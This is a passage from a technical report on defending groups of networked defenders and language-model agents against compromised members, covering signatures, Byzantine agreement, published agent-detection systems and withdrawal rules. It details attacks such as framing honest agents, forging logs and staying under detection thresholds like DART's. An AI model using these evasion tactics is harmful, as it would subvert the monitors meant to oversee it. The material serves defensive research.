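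A forged source address works because the receiver has no proof of who sent the packet. A digital signature provides that proof. The sender computes a short code from the message and a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the secret key signed the message and that nobody has altered it since. A running number inside the message lets the receiver reject a genuine alert that an attacker has recorded and sent again. In the convoy, where the data bus did not authenticate modules, signatures would have stopped a hijacked media module from publishing positions in the positioning module's name.

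A signature proves where a message came from, but not that it is true. A web server that signs its log also signs whatever false text a visitor typed into the username field. An intruder who controls a machine can sign false messages with its key. An attacker can still delay or delete messages, and the running number will reveal the gap but not who caused it.

The operator must also decide what a failed check means. If a defender lowers a partner's trust score whenever a message in that partner's name has an invalid signature, an outsider could ruin the score by sending such messages. The defender should discard them without lowering anyone's trust score.

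### Comparing metrics, traces and logs

Operators often have several records of the same activity. Metrics are running counts, traces follow a request from one service to the next, and logs list individual events. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026), a survey of language-model agents that run networks and IT services, gives the example of an agent that queries all three to find out why a service has slowed down. It also lists compromised operational evidence among the threats to such agents.

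If m, t and l are estimates of one quantity from metrics, traces and logs, a defender can accept them only when

max(|m − t|, |t − l|, |m − l|) ≤ ε

where ε is the largest difference it tolerates. Suppose ε is 50 requests per minute and the three estimates are 980, 1,000 and 1,010. The largest difference is 30, so the defender accepts them. If an attacker adds 600 fake log entries per minute, the log's estimate rises to 1,610 and the defender rejects the picture. The attacker could still add 20 entries without being noticed.

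A more serious weakness of this rule is that an attacker who can corrupt any one source can make the defender reject all three. If the defender then stops acting, the attacker has caused a withdrawal. Using the middle value avoids this, because when only one of the three sources is false, the middle value always lies within the range of the other two. In the example, the middle value with the fake entries is 1,000, so the defender can carry on. The attacker would have to corrupt a second source to move it further.

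Neither rule helps if the sources share a weakness. If all three sources pass through one collecting program, an intruder who controls that program can make them all show the same false information. Comparing counts also doesn't reveal an attacker's purpose. If the attacker sends 600 real requests per minute, all three sources will correctly show 600.

### What Byzantine agreement guarantees

Defenders that act together also have to agree on what happened. A Byzantine agreement protocol brings all honest members to the same decision even if up to f others are Byzantine. Without signatures, this takes at least 3f + 1 members, or seven if f is two.

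If attackers have captured two members of a group of seven and messages may arrive late, a defender can't wait for more than five reports, including its own, because the captured members might never report. But the two missing reports might come from honest members with slow connections, in which case two of the five are false. The three honest reports still outvote them. In a group of six, the defender would have to decide after four reports, and two false ones could produce a tie. In general, if f of n members are captured, the defender is left with at least n − 2f honest reports. These must outnumber f false ones, so n must be greater than 3f.

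Signatures let members prove what a liar told them, so a group with f liars can reach agreement with fewer than 3f + 1 members if every message arrives within a known time. If an attacker can delay messages for an unknown time, the group needs 3f + 1 members even with signatures.

None of this protects the group from a false signal that reaches everyone. These protocols normally guarantee that if all honest members start with the same view, the group will adopt it. If a forged packet convinces all of them that a partner is attacking, a protocol with this guarantee will make the group adopt that false view.

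The protocol offers some protection if the attacker deceives only a few members. A member that reports a falsehood in good faith does no more harm than a liar could, so both count towards the same limit. Seven defenders can therefore reach the right decision with one captured member and one deceived member, provided the other five have seen the truth. This is no longer guaranteed with two captured and one deceived. Giving members different sources of evidence helps, because one forgery then deceives fewer of them.

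### Four systems that score their partners

Agreement protocols limit the damage from lying agents without identifying them. Four recent systems for groups of language-model agents try to identify the liars and cut them off.

In *SentinelNet*, Feng and Pan (2025) give each agent a small language model that scores its partners' messages. They trained it on simulated debates, using pairs of good and bad answers. After every round, the agent permanently stops listening to the k partners with the lowest scores.

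*To trust or not to trust* (He, Dai and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that checks messages using attention weights, the numbers inside a language model that determine how much each word influences the next. Simple classifiers use these weights to detect six faults in a message: factual errors, contradictions, irrelevance, bias, unclear expression and poor writing. The system drops any message the classifiers flag. In a further test, it also removed any agent with more than 80% of its messages flagged over the last 20 queries.

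*BlindGuard* (Miao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trains its detector only on groups without attackers. The detector represents the meaning of each agent's reply as a list of numbers, compares it with the replies of the agent's neighbours and of the whole group, and cuts off the three agents whose replies differ most.

*DART* gives each completed task an anomaly score between 0 and 1. It permanently isolates an agent whose average score over its last five tasks reaches 0.65.

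| System | Attackers caught | Effect on honest agents |
|---|---|---|
| Feng and Pan | 86–91% of malicious agents | 8–13% wrongly flagged |
| He and colleagues | 77–90% of malicious messages, and every attacked agent | 7–10% of messages wrongly flagged, no agents removed in runs without attacks |
| Miao and colleagues | AUROC of 0.60–0.94 | One cut off for each attacker missed |
| *DART* | All three malicious agents | None of 19 isolated |

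The figures are not directly comparable because they measure different things and the systems faced different attacks. Feng and Pan write in their abstract that detection comes close to 100% within two rounds, but their detailed results show an overall accuracy of 85.9% to 92.1%. Their test groups had five honest agents and three malicious ones. At the reported error rates, the system would wrongly flag an honest agent in about half the groups. It still helped the groups answer correctly. Under one persuasion-based attack, the groups' accuracy rose from 70% to 90% by the third round.

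Another drawback of SentinelNet's ranking is that it always drops the k lowest-ranked agents, so even a group without attackers loses honest members. The detector's training labels depend on whether an answer was correct, so it learns to recognise mistakes rather than malice. An honest agent that struggles with a difficult question can therefore look like an attacker.

The reported false-alarm rate for the attention-based system is probably too low for a similar reason. He and colleagues counted false alarms only on questions that the group answered correctly. Without any attack or defence, their groups got 29% to 48% of questions wrong, so the count leaves out many of the honest messages most likely to look faulty. Their table also shows that the system lowered accuracy by up to 4.1 points when there was no attack, although they write that the loss was less than two points.

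BlindGuard's main tests don't show whether it can determine how many agents to exclude, because exactly three agents were malicious and the system always flagged three. In a group with no malicious agents, that rule would cut off three honest ones. Miao and colleagues also tried a version that flags every agent scoring above a fixed threshold. It limited attacks about as well in most cases, but they report only the attacks that succeeded, not how many honest agents it cut off.

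BlindGuard has an advantage against new kinds of attack, which matters because an attacker can choose a method that the defender has never seen. A competing detector, trained on labelled examples of one attack, had an AUROC of 0.60 to 0.64 on a different one, while BlindGuard reached 0.73 to 0.79.

DART isolated its three attackers 2, 11 and 20 rounds after they turned malicious. The group's success rate was 87.6% during the phase the paper calls the active attack, and 99.8% afterwards. The first figure understates the attack's effect, because that phase includes 14 rounds after the last attacker was isolated. DART isolated no honest agents, but this result depends on the threshold. In a separate simulation, lowering the threshold to 0.35 cut the average delay to 7.3 rounds but led to the isolation of 13.2% of honest agents.

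### Attackers who frame honest members

All four systems treat a suspicious message as evidence against its apparent sender. An attacker who wants to break up the group can exploit this by making an honest member look malicious. None of the teams set out to measure this threat, but one of the attacks that He and colleagues used resembles it.

In that attack, someone intercepts the messages between one agent and the others and rewrites them so that the group refuses its task. Undefended groups under this attack refused between 74% and 95% of ordinary questions. This is a form of induced withdrawal, although the agents were answering exam and programming questions rather than defending a network.

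Dropping suspicious messages reduced refusals to between 14% and 25%, and removing the flagged agent reduced them to 2.5% or less. He et al. count every removal as a success. But an attacker needs to control only the agent's messages, so the removed agent may be healthy, and every removal would also be a success for an attacker who wanted that agent gone.

Signed messages would prevent this version of the attack. A stricter removal rule would help less, because it also protects real traitors. Suppose the system flags 85% of altered messages and 8% of honest ones, and each agent sends one message per query. If an attacker alters every message from an honest agent, that agent exceeds the 80% limit in about two thirds of 20-query periods. A traitor that corrupts only 70% of its own messages exceeds it in about one period in forty. The system would therefore usually remove the honest agent before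 the traitor.

An attacker could not frame an honest agent in DART just by slowing it down, because lateness adds at most 0.10 to the anomaly score, far below the threshold of 0.65. Failure, low quality and failed verification together contribute up to 0.80, so an attacker who could spoil an honest agent's work before its evaluation would have to do so in at least four of five consecutive tasks. A traitor that corrupted exactly three tasks in every five would keep its average score near 0.5 and stay in the group. The paper states that attackers who know the threshold were not tested.

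BlindGuard is vulnerable in a different way, because it treats disagreement with the group as a sign of malice. Suppose a forged log leads six of seven defenders to classify a server as safe, while the seventh has independent evidence of an intruder. BlindGuard would probably cut off the seventh as an outlier, even though it is the only one that is right.

Miao and colleagues tested two cleverer attacks. In one, a malicious agent drew attention to itself with irrelevant text while its accomplices tried to avoid notice. In the other, malicious agents imitated the reasoning behind the correct answer while arguing for a wrong one. BlindGuard still detected malicious agents fairly well in both tests, with an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.84 in the second. But the attackers were trying to protect themselves, so the tests don't show whether they could get an honest agent excluded.

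Feng and Pan only discuss attackers who adapt to their system. They argue that imitating a good style won't work because the detector judges content. That may be so, but a ranking also gives attackers an easier target, because they don't have to look honest if they can make enough honest partners score lower than they do.

### False positions in a robot fleet

A robot's partners can see whether it completed a physical task, which is evidence that groups of language models often lack. Francos, Garces and colleagues (2026) use this evidence in *Trust-Aware Sequential Decision Making and Rollout Planning for Resilient Multi-Robot Systems* to protect a fleet of vehicles that picks up and delivers passengers. A central planner assigns each request based on the positions that the vehicles report.

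A compromised vehicle reports a false position near a waiting passenger, receives the assignment and never turns up. If the nearest honest vehicle is five minutes away, the compromised one might report a position one minute away. The passenger then waits until the planner reassigns the trip or the request expires. The attackers in this study limit the distance between their true and reported positions to avoid detection, and they coordinate their false reports to win as many assignments as possible.

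The planner's monitor estimates how reliable each vehicle's reported position is, using a model based on real recordings of falsified satellite signals. It also tracks whether the vehicle picks up passengers, how often its assignments change and how many of its requests expire. It uses both kinds of evidence to class each vehicle as cooperative, suspect or adversarial, and removes the adversarial ones from later plans.

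Undetected attackers also damage planning. The planner uses rollout, which simulates the consequences of each possible assignment before choosing one. If it simulates attackers' vehicles as if they will pick people up, it tends to choose the wrong assignments and can do worse than the simple rule that rollout is meant to improve. In simulations based on taxi journeys in San Francisco, Francos and colleagues found that removing detected attackers restored the advantage of planning ahead. They also found that small falsifications could destabilise the fleet while remaining hard to detect from position data alone, which made evidence from completed trips valuable.

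The study assumes that cooperative vehicles always report their true positions. An outsider could break that assumption by sending false satellite signals to a healthy vehicle. The vehicle would then report the wrong position while still cooperating, and might also fail to reach its passengers, so both kinds of evidence would count against it. Removing it from the plan might be right while the interference lasts, since it can't do its job, but it would be wrong to treat it as an enemy afterwards.

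### When leaving is worth the loss

The rule for excluding a partner also tells a defender when to leave one. L is now the loss from staying with a compromised partner, and G the loss from leaving an honest one. If the other two outcomes involve no loss, the expected loss is pL from staying and (1 − p)G from leaving, so the defender should leave only when

pL > (1 − p)G

With the 15% chance of compromise that follows from a single disagreement and L = 100, staying has an expected loss of 15. If the loss from leaving an honest partner is 10, leaving has an expected loss of 8.5 and is the better choice. If that loss is 30, the expected loss from leaving is 25.5 and the defender should stay.

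The same rule can be written as a limit on p:

p > G / (L + G)

With L at 100, the limit is about 9% if G is 10 and about 23% if G is 30. In the second case, an attacker would have to raise the defender's suspicion from 15% to over 23% to make it leave. The attacker could instead exaggerate the danger, because at 15% suspicion the defender would also leave if it believed it could lose more than 170 by staying. If the defender calculates its losses from live data, such as the number of sensitive files a partner can reach, the attacker could falsify that data too.

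Leaving can also do harm when the partner really is compromised, for instance because the defender abandons three honest partners along with it. If leaving causes a loss of G in either case, the defender should leave only when pL > G. The choice of rule matters in close cases. If pL is 15 and G is 17, the first rule favours leaving, because 0.85 × 17 is 14.45, but this rule favours staying, because 15 is less than 17.

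Both rules depend on accurate estimates. An operator can reduce this dependence by making withdrawal smaller, shorter, slower or easier to reverse. It can also lower the coordination threshold by redesigning the task so that fewer defenders have to take part.

### Partial participation

A defender can reject some of what a partner contributes and keep the rest. The results of He and colleagues allow a rough comparison between dropping an agent's suspicious messages and removing the agent. For the three attacks that aimed at wrong answers, the error rates of the two methods differed by at most four points, and usually by less than two. Removal did clearly better only against the fourth attack, which caused refusals. Dropping messages therefore provided most of the benefit against three of the four attacks, without the risk of losing a healthy agent.

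The comparison has limits. The agents were answering questions that one of them could have answered alone, so the tests provide little evidence about a group that needs every member to block an intruder. Exclusion in SentinelNet is also partial in a sense, because each agent keeps its own list of excluded partners. If one agent wrongly distrusts a partner, the others can still listen to it, although agents running copies of the same detector are likely to make the same mistake.

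A traitor can exploit partial participation by behaving well in the role its partners check while doing harm in another role they still allow. For example, a partner whose alerts the group ignores might still be allowed to change firewall rules. The group should therefore first restrict the roles in which a lie would do the most damage.

An operator can also test a withdrawal on a small scale. Bilal and colleagues describe this approach for network changes, in which an agent applies a change to a small part of the system and reverses it if something goes wrong. They recommend checks that the agent can't bypass, even if it reads a persuasive log entry. A defender could similarly block a tenth of a partner's traffic and measure the effect before blocking the rest. An attacker who noticed the trial could overload the service at that moment, so that the defender blamed its own block and lifted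 it. The survey found fairly strong evidence for agents that read data and diagnose faults, but much less for agents that change configurations, such as those that isolate a computer.

### Isolation that expires

A time limit on isolation reduces the loss from a mistaken withdrawal. Suppose that isolating an honest partner causes a loss of 1 for every hour it lasts, and that staff would take 30 hours to notice the mistake. A 10-hour limit cuts the loss from 30 to 10. If there is a 15% chance that the partner is compromised, and staying connected to a compromised partner would cause a loss of 100, the limit makes isolation the better choice instead of the worse one, as long as the shorter isolation still prevents most of that loss.

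A time limit works only if someone examines the partner during the 10 hours, because a compromised partner is still compromised when it reconnects. Microsoft's automatic isolation already uses a time limit. Enriquez's test network showed how widely automatic containment can spread, but not how much a time limit reduces the damage.

An attacker can renew the isolation each time it ends, as with a blocked address. If the defender doubles the length of each new isolation, starting at one hour, eight false alarms can keep an honest partner out for more than ten days in total. An attacker who controls the partner can instead stay quiet until the isolation expires.

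Operators can also limit how many members the group may isolate at once, much as Enriquez recommends system-wide limits on containment. This would stop one false signal from disabling the whole group. But if the limit is two, an attacker can frame two healthy members first, and the group then can't isolate the member the attacker controls. Staff therefore need a way to override the limit.

### Confirmation before leaving

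Before it leaves, a defender can ask for confirmation from a source that doesn't depend on the first one. Suppose again that p is 15%, L is 100 and G is 30. Without a check, the best choice is to stay, with an expected loss of 15. Now suppose an independent source confirms 90% of true suspicions and 5% of false ones, and the defender leaves only if it confirms. The expected loss becomes

0.15 × 0.10 × 100 + 0.85 × 0.05 × 30 ≈ 2.8

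The first term is the loss from traitors that the check misses, and the second is the loss from leaving honest partners.

Checking takes time, and a compromised partner can do damage during the wait. In this example, checking is still worthwhile unless the partner could do about 90% of its total damage before the answer arrives. If the loss from leaving an honest partner is only 10, that limit falls to just under half, because leaving at once then risks little. Checking therefore suits decisions where a wrongful withdrawal would do a lot of harm and the threat develops slowly. It is poorly suited to ransomware, which can encrypt many files within minutes.

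Mao and colleagues tried remedies that partly test this idea. The remedies prevented most wrongful reversals, but the test included no true accusations, so it doesn't show how often confirmation would delay a necessary change.

Partners can also act as the second source. If an attacker may have captured up to two members of a group, a defender that waits for three accusers will hear from at least one that the attacker does not control. But that member may have read the same forged log as the others, so the defender should also count how many separate pieces of evidence support the accusation.

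An attacker who can't forge the confirmation may still be able to block it, so the defender needs a rule for what to do when no confirmation arrives. If the rule is to stay, an attacker can protect a captured partner by blocking the confirmation, and if the rule is to withdraw, an attacker can break up the group the same way. Temporarily restricting the partner's most dangerous permissions is a reasonable compromise, because neither attacker fully succeeds.

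### Readmission

Small error rates add up when exclusion is permanent. If a group has a 1% chance of wrongly excluding each honest member in each round, it will lose about 39% of them after 50 rounds. If excluded members instead return after ten rounds, about 9% of honest members will be missing at any time in the long run.

Temporary exclusion also lets traitors return. If the group takes 20 rounds to detect a traitor, as DART did in its slowest case, and then excludes it for ten rounds, the traitor is active for two thirds of the time. A group that readmits members therefore has to treat them more cautiously than before, for example by checking all their work for a while. A patient attacker can behave well during this probation, as DART's attackers did for the first 29 rounds.

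SentinelNet and DART both exclude members permanently, so their experiments don't test how well readmission works. DART lets an agent's reputation recover after a few failures, but only while the agent remains in the group. An isolated agent receives no tasks, so it cannot regain its reputation through good work.

Readmission shouldn't depend only on the excluded member's later behaviour. The group can also re-examine the evidence that led to the exclusion. If the only evidence was a forged log entry, removing it should restore the member's previous score at once. Defenders must therefore record which observations lowered each score and keep those records where an intruder can't alter them. An attacker who can alter these records could make genuine evidence look forged and get a captured member readmitted.
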